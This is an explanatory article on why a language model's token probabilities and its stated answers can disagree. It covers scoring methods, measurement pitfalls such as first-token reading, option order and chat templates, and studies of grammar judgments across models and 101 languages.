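# When a language model's token probabilities and its stated answers disagree: is the gap a kind of misalignment?

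## What does a language model's probability for a text tell us, and how can its answers differ?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Researchers can look up the probability a model assigns to a sentence, or they can ask the model a question about the sentence. The probability and the reply often disagree. For example, a model may give a grammatical sentence far more probability than an ungrammatical variant, yet pick the ungrammatical one when a user asks which is correct. Researchers have found similar disagreements over chance, confidence, prejudice and political values.

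Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, give two reasons to care whether a model's stated answers match its token probabilities. A model that could report its own internal states would be easier to interpret and rely on, and linguists could question it much as they question a native speaker. Token probabilities and stated answers both rest on the same arithmetic. Whether a disagreement between them also amounts to misalignment, a system's failure to pursue what its designers or users intend, depends on what each one measures.

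### From tokens to the probability of a text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some preceding text (the context), the network computes one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit u and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

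P(token i | context) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words and the context "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities (*Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, Oliver's Notes), so only the differences between logits matter. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, which is 0.3 for "all" and "the".

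To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. It can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 10 brings all four words close to 0.25.

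The same machinery can score a text that somebody else wrote. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Products of many small numbers soon become unmanageably tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(x₁, x₂, … xₙ) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, … xₙ₋₁)

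This sum is the log probability of the text. The term "probability score" can mean either this sum or the log probability of a single word in its context. Scoring involves no sampling, so the result is the same on every run, apart from minor numerical differences (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Taken literally, the score measures how likely the model is to produce exactly this text in this context. That is not the same as how true the text is, or how grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, make the point with a simple model of where sentences come from. A speaker has a message m and renders it either according to the grammar (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0), so the probability of a sentence s is

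P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

with the sum running over all messages and both values of g. A sentence can therefore score badly because it contains an error, or merely because few people would want to express its message. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is good English, but "He went to the store herself" may well get the higher score, since sentences about some man or other are so much more common than sentences about a Cordelia. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the correct "The moons emerge" less probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge". Earth has one moon, and people write accordingly.

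The usual remedy is to compare a minimal pair, two texts that differ in only one respect. If both carry nearly the same message, P(m) nearly cancels and most of the remaining difference comes from grammar. Hu and colleagues tested this reasoning on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Within pairs, differences in log probability correlated with differences in human acceptability judgments. Across unrelated sentences, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly, as their account predicts. A single score is therefore weak evidence about grammar, and even a comparison can mislead when the two texts differ in length or word frequency.

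### Base models and tuned models

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It has three main ingredients:

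- Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses.
- Preference training uses comparisons in which people, or other models, have marked one of two responses as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves.
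- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose results a program can check. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, lists unit tests for code and exact-match checks among the possible judges.

The outcome is a tuned model, which papers also call instruction-tuned, instruct or aligned. The Olmo 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI is a fully documented example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then made a reasoning version by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR in turn. They released the intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models, so anyone can score the same sentence before and after each stage. Lambert describes some more elaborate recipes from 2026, in which laboratories train many specialist models and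 then distil their skills into one. Much of the training still consists of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A tuned model still computes a probability distribution over the next token at every step, and researchers can score texts with it as they would with a base model if they have access to the probabilities. Most commercial developers do not expose them in full, which is why Song and colleagues tested only models with open weights, 21 in all. But post-training rewards good responses and not just likely text, so a tuned model's probabilities are no longer a plain estimate of what people write. It also works in a conversation format, in which special markers show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. A bare sentence is therefore a very different input from a chat question about that sentence.

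### Three ways of reading a model

Besides measuring the probability a model gives a text, researchers can ask the model a direct question. Its stated answer is what it writes, or would most probably write, in reply. To find this answer, researchers either let the model generate a reply and search that reply for the answer, or offer labelled options and compare the probabilities of the labels. Lambert notes that comparing probabilities is more common for base models, which lack the question-and-answer format, while generated answers are standard after post-training.

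The third way uses an earlier stage of the computation. Between reading its input and producing token probabilities, a network computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. The last step before the softmax multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix, the readout, to give the logits. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to recover some piece of information from the hidden states, without using the readout or changing the model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a probe to separate what a hidden state encodes from what the model's readout expresses. It also decodes the same hidden state with readouts from other points in training, which shows how much of a change in the output came from the readout alone.

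Probes can find information that prompts do not bring out. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports a probe that reached 66.7% on a three-way test of emphasis in speech, using hidden states from the model Qwen3.8 27B. The paper notes that although a classifier with labelled data can recover this information, the model may not be able to use it when it writes. The advantage of probes also varies with the task. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), which tested analogies, probes of open models beat prompts to the same models on rhetorical analogies, but on analogies between stories both scored equally low, at about 0.35 on the paper's precision measure. So probes do not reliably reveal competence that prompts miss.

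Probes and probability scores also overlap in what they measure. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple regression could recover much of a text's log probability from the hidden states. Adding log probabilities to a grammaticality probe improved it very little, because the hidden states already contained most of that information. Since the three measures overlap but can still give different results, a claim that a model "knows" something is incomplete without naming the measure used.

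### One model, two contexts

The phrase "The keys to the cabinet", from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), can illustrate how a model's scores and answers can differ. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 as the next word, "is" 0.1, and other words the remaining 0.3. The score is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.1, which is 1.79. It is positive because the correct form, "are", is more probable. Scoring the two sentences from the beginning through the verb would give the same result, because their first five words are identical and the terms for those words in the chain rule cancel.

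A user then shows the same model both sentences, labelled 1 and 2, and asks which is correct. The model gives 0.45 to the correct sentence's label and 0.55 to the other. The log ratio is ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20, so the stated answer is wrong by a small margin. Greedy decoding would print the wrong label every time. Ordinary sampling would print it 55% of the time, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 about 60%.

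The 1.79 and the −0.20 both come from token probabilities. The same network produced both figures, with the same weights, readout and softmax, and only the context changed. The gap is therefore between one model's outputs in two contexts, and not simply between what is inside the model and what it outputs. Song and colleagues define one measurement as the difference in log probability between two sentences, and the other as the difference in log probability between two answer labels after a question. Of the three ways of reading a model, only the probe bypasses the output probabilities.

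How closely a model's probabilities should match its answers depends on the question. If the question is which word is most likely to come next after "The keys to the cabinet", then, as Hu and Levy observe, a model that performed the task perfectly would give the same distribution over words with the question as without it. "Which sentence is correct?" does not ask about likelihood, so we can only expect the two measurements to favor the same sentence, and only if the sentences form a proper minimal pair. "He went to the store herself" and the sentence about Cordelia do not form one, so a model can assign the first a higher probability and still answer, without contradiction, that the Cordelia sentence is the grammatical one.

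Even with a good pair, the chain rule and the softmax don't tie the probability of a label in one context to the probability of a verb in another. Training has to create that link, and answering the question also requires more than knowledge of sentence structure. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It would understand sentence structure just as well, but it could not answer the question. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of the context for the final label. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the reasoning the model might produce, so a label that is unlikely immediately after the question can be nearly certain a few hundred tokens later.

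In the keys example the score is right and the answer is wrong, but the reverse also happens. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.3-70B figures on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff, on surgical wards and elsewhere, and introduced an employee named Sam without specifying Sam's ward. When they asked for the probability that Sam suffers from anxiety and offered five options, the model put 99.96% on the correct one, 11%. When it continued an open-ended reply about Sam instead, it named anxiety as the likely condition, then calculated figures that put burnout ahead, at 14.56% against 10.54%. The two tasks differ somewhat, since the first needs one calculation and the second a comparison of three. Still, the model could do the arithmetic but named the wrong condition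 in its open-ended reply.

Model size seems to affect which method is more accurate. Song and colleagues tested models on grammatical minimal pairs. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, while models with 70 billion or more did better when asked directly. The researchers suggest that this is because larger and newer models handle the demands of the question better.

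## How is the gap measured, and how much of it comes from the measurement?

Measuring the gap requires a probability score and a stated answer to the same question. If researchers misread either one, they may report a disagreement that comes from their method rather than from the model.

### The standard procedures

Most studies use one or more of four procedures:

- To compare minimal pairs, researchers score each text separately, with no question attached, and count how often the acceptable text has the higher log probability.
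- To score answer options, they put a question in the prompt and treat each permitted answer as a continuation. The answer with the highest log probability counts as the model's choice.
- To read the first answer token, they list the options under letters and run the model once, up to the point where its reply would begin. They look up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, ignore every other token, and take the largest.
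- To parse written answers, they let the model write its reply and then assign the reply to an option, using a text-matching rule, a trained classifier or a second language model as judge.

The pair comparison gives a probability score. The other three procedures estimate the stated answer, so where their results differ, at least one estimate of what the model would write is wrong.

Comparing scores within matched pairs distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences fairly well. In English tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in about 80% of pairs. When the sentences were unmatched, a grammatical one outscored an ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

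The first three procedures also need access to token probabilities. For *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, researchers could read GPT-4o's 20 most probable tokens through OpenAI's interface. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 offered no such function, and researchers studying models like these have only the written answer.

### First tokens and written answers

Reading a model's answer from its first-token probabilities takes one run of the model and no parsing, and it was long the usual way to grade multiple-choice tests. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this method with the full replies of six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They put 414 opinion-survey questions to each model ten times, shuffling the options each time, and trained a classifier to sort the replies. The first-token choice differed from the written one 66.2%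 of the time for the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion version. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the mismatch rates for the same two models were 51.4% and 13.2%. The smaller model scored 41.0% on MMLU by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens.

The main cause of the mismatch is that tuned models don't begin their replies with a letter. In one example, a model was asked how much it worried about being the victim of a terrorist attack. "C" (worry a lot) was the most probable of the option letters, but the reply opened with "Sure!" and went on to choose A, "Worry a little". The measurement had compared the probabilities of openings that the model was not going to use. Refusals added to the mismatch, since the 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer about half of the survey questions. Telling the models to start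 with a single letter helped most of them but did not remove the problem.

Newer models also often start their replies with something other than an option letter. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most probable first token was an option letter. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the rate was 9.5%. It rose to 99.3% when the researchers began the reply for the model with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Even a valid letter can mislead, because "A" may be the first word of "A possible answer could be C".

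The letters carried a good deal of information even when they were improbable. When the researchers compared only the letters, Llama-3.1-8B got 63.1% of MMLU right without the supplied opening and 68.4% with it. Gemma-2-9B, though, got 33.9% without it and 72.1% with it. So a first-token score taken at the wrong place may be nearly right or badly wrong, and it is hard to tell which without checking.

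A high first-token probability is not a reliable sign of the answer either. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that tuned Gemma4-31B puts a probability of 0.995 on a single opening token when it solves school mathematics problems. It solved almost as many problems when the researchers forced it to start with other openings, some with probabilities below one in a million, so the 0.995 reflects how the model habitually phrases its opening.

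Written answers are also difficult to measure, because they have to be sorted. A text-matching rule sorted Wang and colleagues' survey replies correctly only 55% of the time, while their trained classifier reached 99%. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of models' sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how their answers are graded. When they compared option probabilities, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 wordings of the instructions. When a judge model graded the written replies instead, accuracy stayed near 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. People who graded a sample of the replies mostly agreed with the judge.

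### Wording and length

Scoring whole answers avoids the problem of openings but creates another, because an answer's probability is split among its different wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". Suppose a model gives "computer" a probability of 0.30, "PC" 0.25 and "calculator" 0.35, and the test offers only "computer" and "calculator". The scoring picks "calculator", although the two wordings of the correct answer have a total probability of 0.55.

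Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting each option according to how likely it is in that kind of task anyway, before the particular question comes in. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) adds up the probability lost to synonyms across all options:

competition = Σ [P(all wordings of the option | question) − P(listed wording | question)]

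The paper also shows that regrouping synonyms can't change the choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the top option's lead over the runner-up. In the computer example, the outside probability is 0.35 and the lead is only 0.05, so the choice isn't guaranteed to hold.

Longer answers tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. A one-token answer with probability 0.3 has a log probability of −1.20. A three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.6 has a lower one, −1.53, but its average per token is higher, at −0.51. Averaging can overcorrect, since the later words of a set phrase are nearly certain once the first has appeared. A further correction also subtracts each token's general log frequency, so that a sentence doesn't score lower just because it contains rare words. Averaging and this frequency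 correction worked best in Hu and colleagues' comparison of unmatched sentences, though neither worked well.

### Option order and labels

Listing the options under letters reduces the competition between wordings, but models prefer particular letters and positions. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under each letter. One question was which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose A in all four rotations. A was "heat", the correct answer, in the original order and "electrical", "solar" and "light" in the others, so testing only the original order would have counted the model as knowing the answer.

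A common measure of letter bias is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. Ok and colleagues proved that under balanced rotations it is exactly a product:

letter bias = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the fraction of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among those questions. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.1 has the same bias, 0.04, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.4.

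Corrections for letter bias address different problems. Dividing each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter reduced the skew toward certain letters, but hardly changed how often the model's answer flipped when the options were reordered. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips. However, it raised accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points, while the share of questions the model consistently got wrong rose by 6.2 points. An answer that stays the same when the options are reordered may therefore still be wrong.

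Answers flipped most often when the two leading options had similar probabilities. In these near-ties, changing the order of the options can create or remove a disagreement between the stated answer and the probability score, and researchers can't detect this from a single run.

### Chat templates and unlisted tokens

When researchers compare a fixed list of answers, they usually rescale the listed probabilities to add up to one. The result is a tidy distribution even if the model gave the listed answers almost no probability. Some probability was also lost this way in the experiments by Mondal and colleagues. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this went badly wrong.

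In their prompt, they quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. They then asked the model to predict how many of 100 readers would answer correctly after seeing only a short note about the passage, and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as replies. The scoring compared the probabilities of these five numbers as the first token of the reply, but the models tended to answer the quoted question first. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost exactly 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. When it was allowed to write freely, it printed "A" and then, on the next line, its forecast of 50.

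Guo and colleagues tested how this affected the forecasts on 240 passages, checking each forecast against whether a reader model given only the note had answered correctly. They compared pairs of passages, one that the reader got right and one that it got wrong. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecast was higher for the right one 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. When the reply was made to start with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the figure was 61.5%. The models, passages and five options were the same, so without those words the researchers were reading the probabilities at a place that hid the forecasts' modest predictive value. Even the improved forecasts were slightly worse than saying 50% every time, by the usual measure of squared error.

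Guo and colleagues scored nine models with this prompt. Until the researchers supplied the opening words, the median total probability on the five numbers was below half for every model. One of the nine was Qwen3-32B, so using a larger model doesn't guarantee a high total. On three Qwen3 models, deleting the quoted question's instruction also removed the premature letters. Some scores can still be useful when the total is low, as the letters of Llama-3.1-8B showed. For one common confidence measure, rescaling between "True" and "False" was enough to recover a useful ranking.

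Chat templates, which wrap a message in conversation markers, can cause the same kind of loss. The templates of Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B end without a space, so on many questions the most probable next token was a bare space, which was not among the listed answers. Guo and colleagues put a space in front of every option in a published prompt for grading text. On Qwen3-4B, this raised the total probability of the listed answers from about 0.00001 to 0.99, but all five options then began with the same space token, so their first-token scores were identical. They also cite *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025), which found that the treatment of this space could change accuracy by up to 11% and reorder the ranking of models.

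Supplying the opening words of the reply doesn't always help either. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, measured the probability that a tuned model replies with a valid bare number. That probability ranged from nearly 1 to less than 1 in 10,000, and it was lowest for Mistral-7B-Instruct with the opening words supplied.

### Correct answers in collapsed scores

A model can also choose the same option for nearly every question and still have useful information in its scores. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave models logic problems with three possible answers, "true", "false" and "unknown", each correct a third of the time. They scored each answer as a complete string. On a test set with unfamiliar vocabulary, Qwen3.5-9B's highest-scoring answer was "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems, and its accuracy was 33.3%. A probe reached 83.0%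 accuracy when trained on hidden states from just before the answer.

Such a result looks like a large gap between what the model encodes and what it answers. But perhaps "unknown" simply had a head start on every problem. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a constant to each answer's score. They chose the constants on separate problems, without looking at the correct answers, so that each answer would win about a third of the time. The paper gives this example, in which the correct answer is "true":

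| | "True" | "Unknown" | "False" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score before the correction | −5.89 | −3.49 | −6.18 |
| Constant added | +3.25 | 0 | +1.55 |
| Score after the correction | −2.64 | −3.49 | −4.63 |

Accuracy rose to 60.2%. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, it rose from 33.4% to 67.8%. Choosing the constants with 25 unlabelled problems worked almost as well as choosing them with 1,000.

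Balancing the answers can't produce such gains by itself. Shuffling the corrected answers among the problems, which keeps the number of each answer the same, should reduce accuracy to about a third. Yan and colleagues tested this on ProofWriter problems that a simple word-counting classifier had got wrong. Qwen3.5-9B's corrected answers were 30.5 percentage points more accurate than the shuffled ones, so the raw scores must have contained information about the individual problems.

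The paper concludes that many apparent failures of reasoning are merely failures of expression, which seems too strong. Even after correction, about a third of the ProofWriter answers were wrong, and the method gave no reliable gain for two models from Pythia, an older open family. The method also requires knowing how common each answer should be, which is easy in a balanced test and much harder elsewhere. The experiments scored fixed strings, so they don't show whether the models would have written "unknown" as often in a free reply. The collapse also appeared in base models, so post-training alone can't explain it.

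### How much difference does rewording make?

The probability score and the stated answer come from different prompts, and any change of prompt changes probabilities somewhat. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička et al., 2026) measured this effect by keeping the text the same and changing the prompt. The researchers had the base model Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded each token's probability as it was generated. Then they scored the same tokens after other prompts. Some asked for a poem in different words, and others presented the poem and asked for a rating or an opinion. The study compared only the probability scores and didn't collect the model's opinions.

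The control in the first experiment replaced "Please write a poem about" the animal with "I would like you to write a poem about" it. This rewording changed the token probabilities by 0.010 on average. A request to rate the poem changed them by 0.034, about 3.5 times as much. But the two writing prompts were close paraphrases. When the researchers used four writing prompts, including one that mentioned a child who wanted to hear a poem, the average distance among them rose to about 0.02. The distance from these to three rating or opinion prompts stayed at about 0.035, so the ratio fell to 1.8.

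There is still a difference to explain. Every rating or opinion prompt lay further from the writing prompts than any two writing prompts lay from each other, and four other models gave ratios between 1.5 and 2.1. However, more varied controls had cut the apparent effect almost in half, and nobody knows how far even more variety would cut it. The text was identical throughout, so neither a lack of knowledge nor a reluctance to answer could have caused the shift. A study that compares one bare sentence with one question about it would count the whole shift as part of the gap.

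### Controls for a study of the gap

Before crediting a gap to the model, researchers should do the following:

1. Use minimal pairs for the probability score, with equal numbers of tokens where possible, and report both summed and averaged log probabilities where the lengths differ.
2. Add up the common wordings of each answer, or check that the probability outside the list is too small to change the choice.
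3. Put every option under every letter equally often, and report how many choices change along with the accuracy.
4. Inspect the exact prompt after the chat template has been applied, down to the last space, and make sure that the options start with different tokens in that context.
5. Report the total probability of the listed answers and the most probable token overall. Guo and colleagues treat a median total below one half as a warning.
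6. Collect written answers as well, keep refusals separate, and have people check a sample of the parsing. If the model reasons before it answers, read the final answer and repeat the run several times.
7. Where one answer wins almost everywhere, test whether a constant for each answer restores accuracy, and compare the result with shuffled predictions.
8. Reword both the scoring prompt and the question in several ways, including some that are not close paraphrases, and compare the gap with the differences that rewording alone produces.

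## Do a model's answers about grammar and chance match the probabilities it assigns?

Grammar is useful for studying the gap because linguists can interpret the probabilities a model assigns to minimal pairs, and researchers can easily ask the model which sentence is better. With dice and coins, the correct probabilities are easy to calculate, so researchers can check both the model's token probabilities and its stated answers against them.

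### Early results on grammar

By 2023, linguists were arguing over how much grammar language models had learned, and some relied on the models' answers. Hu and Levy cite one paper that asked GPT-3 to judge rare constructions and concluded that the model failed to understand even common words. Another asked ChatGPT to compare two sentences and took the result as evidence that language models are poor theories of human language. These conclusions assume that a model whose probabilities reflect the right grammar would also give the right answers.

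Hu and Levy tested that assumption with four tasks. In the first, a model predicted the last word of a sentence. In the second, it chose between two endings, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The other two tasks used 735 pairs of sentences like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In one, the model judged each sentence alone, with yes or no. In the other, it saw both and picked the better one. For every task, they compared the direct probabilities with the results from three styles of prompt: a simple question, an instruction, and a question that put more words between the sentence and the answer.

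They tested three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best results. The few exceptions included the two GPT-3.5 models, which did fairly well with the third style of prompt on the archer task. Models that could do the grammar task did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged one alone. In general, the correlation between scores and answers weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word.

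A model's wrong answer about a sentence was therefore poor evidence that it had not learned the grammar. But the models tested were small or early. The largest Flan-T5 tested had 3 billion parameters, and Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities.

### Why a difference in scores can measure grammar

Hu and Levy treated the direct probabilities as the model's linguistic knowledge. Hu and colleagues later supplied a justification for doing so, using a simple model of how people make errors. Suppose a speaker makes an error with a small probability ε, and there are K different errors to make. A grammatical sentence with the message m then has a probability of about (1 − ε) · P(m). A version with one error has a probability of about (1 − ε) · (ε / K) · P(m). Dividing the first by the second gives

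P(grammatical sentence) / P(version with one error) ≈ K / ε

When two sentences express the same message, the message's probability cancels out of the comparison. If speakers make an error in one sentence out of a hundred, and each sentence offers 50 equally likely errors, the grammatical version is about 5,000 times as probable as any one ungrammatical version, a difference of about 8.5 in log probability. A grammatical sentence would still be less probable than an ungrammatical one if its message were 10,000 times rarer.

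This account predicts that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, since both depend on the same message. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation in English and Chinese, which was weaker when the two sentences were less similar in meaning. In English, score differences also matched human judgments less closely for less similar pairs. Their Chinese set of human judgments, which was much smaller, showed no clear pattern.

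So a model's preference within a good minimal pair is reasonable evidence of what it has learned about grammar, but its answers aren't necessarily worse evidence. Hu and colleagues write that asking models systematically underestimates their knowledge of grammar. That claim fits the six models of 2023 better than it fits some recent ones.

### Agreement pair by pair

Song and colleagues put scores and answers on the same scale. Call the grammatical sentence S₁ and the other S₂. The first measurement, which they call Direct, is

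ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The second, called Meta, comes from a question about the two sentences, to which the model must reply "1" or "2". The researchers ask it twice, with S₁ listed first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂, and average the two results:

ΔMeta = ½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))]

The sign of ΔMeta shows which sentence the model favors, and its size shows how strongly. Asking in both orders cancels out a simple preference for one label. A model that gives "1" a probability of 0.7 and "2" a probability of 0.3 in both orders gets +0.85 from the first prompt and −0.85 from the second, so its ΔMeta is zero. The researchers also added "My answer is" before reading the probabilities, to deal with the first-token problem.

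The study tested 21 models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 pairs of English sentences. The pairs came from BLiMP, a standard collection of minimal pairs, and from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Most models were accurate by both methods, but the two methods agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was around 0.25.

An invented example shows what that number means. Suppose that scores and answers are each right on 85% of pairs. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree 74.5% of the time, mostly because both are usually right. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

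κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With a kappa of 0.25, the two methods would then agree on about 81% of pairs, and each would be right on nearly two thirds of the pairs that the other got wrong. At those levels of accuracy, a low kappa means that answers and scores tend to be wrong on different pairs, not that they usually conflict.

This makes it harder to treat either method's results as the model's real knowledge of grammar, especially because the less accurate method became the more accurate one at about 70 billion parameters.

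### Do the answers draw on the model's own probabilities?

A model's scores and answers should agree somewhat even if they have no direct connection, since both come from training on the same language. Song and colleagues therefore looked for privileged self-access, meaning that a model's answers draw on its own probabilities. If model A has such access, its answers should predict its own scores better than they predict model B's, even when B is almost the same model.

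The researchers chose 294 pairs, avoiding those on which nearly all the models agreed. For every combination of two models, they correlated one model's answers with the other's scores. Then they grouped the combinations by how closely related the models were. Some models differed only in the random numbers that started their training. Others were the base and tuned versions of one model, belonged to the same family, or were unrelated.

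A model's answers predicted its own scores no better than they predicted the scores of closely related models. They did significantly worse only on the scores of unrelated models, where the correlation was just 0.03 lower. The correlation between a model's answers and its own scores never exceeded 0.25. When the researchers accounted for how similar two models' scores were, the answers predicted the model's own scores slightly less well than that similarity would suggest.

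Judging grammar might be too hard for the models, so the researchers repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing the better next word. They used passages from Wikipedia and recent news, along with grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, which have no correct continuation, so two models couldn't agree on them merely because both were right. The researchers still found no sign that a model had special access to its own probabilities.

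Song and colleagues contrast this result with a study by Binder and colleagues, who found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained on the same facts. That study trained its models on the task and did not control for how similar they were beforehand. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they only failed to find an effect, and larger or closed models might behave differently. Their strictest comparison, between models that differed only in their random seed, used only OLMo 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

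Still, in this study, a model's answers about sentences predicted a closely related model's probabilities about as well as they predicted its own. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model answers by looking up its own probabilities.

### Grammar in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to 101 languages and to base models and their tuned versions. Their 121,305 minimal pairs all test agreement, mostly between subject and verb, as in "she acts" rather than "she act". To get a model's stated answers, they showed it both sentences in a pair and asked which was grammatical, allowing only "1" or "2" as a reply, so guessing would be right half the time. The averages give every language the same weight, so the 12 pairs in Warlpiri count for as much as the 3,832 in Russian.

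For the largest model in each of six families, the percentages correct were:

| Model | Scores, base | Answers, base | Scores, tuned | Answers, tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.17 | 73.17 | 79.46 | 74.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.56 | 84.38 | 76.09 | 82.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.88 | 54.51 | 79.19 | 57.31 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.37 | 71.40 | 78.14 | 68.67 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.45 | 81.91 | 82.44 | 80.48 |
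| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.68 | 55.01 | 74.61 | 54.77 |
| Average | 81.85 | 70.06 | 78.32 | 69.60 |

On average, the gap shrank from 11.8 percentage points in the base models to 8.7 in the tuned ones. It shrank because the scores became 3.5 points less accurate, while the accuracy of the answers stayed near 70%. If a study reported only the size of the gap, readers could mistake this for progress.

The results differ considerably between model families. In Llama, more than half of the narrowing came from better answers. In both Qwen models, the gap widened slightly. In Gemma 4, the gap reversed. The accuracy of its scores fell by 9.5 points during post-training while its answers got only slightly worse, which left its answers 6.2 points more accurate than its scores. The base version of Gemma 4 was already nearly as accurate in its answers as in its scores, with well under 70 billion parameters,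 so the size at which answers catch up differs between families.

Tuning can also widen the gap between score accuracy and answer accuracy in smaller models. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the gap grew from 2 points in the base model to more than 27 in the tuned one. Score accuracy rose from 72.22% to 78.18%, while answer accuracy fell from 70.17% to 50.65%, about what guessing would give.

Chen and Jumelet also compared Gemma 4 31B's scores on individual pairs before and after post-training. The scores were right both times on 78.2% of pairs and wrong both times on 4.5%. They went from right to wrong on 14.5% and from wrong to right on 2.9%. In one English pair that went wrong, the post-trained model scored "Many details remain to be worked out" below the version with "remains". The pairs that went wrong tended to have smaller differences in log probability in the base model, with a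 median of 5.0, against 8.0 for pairs that stayed right.

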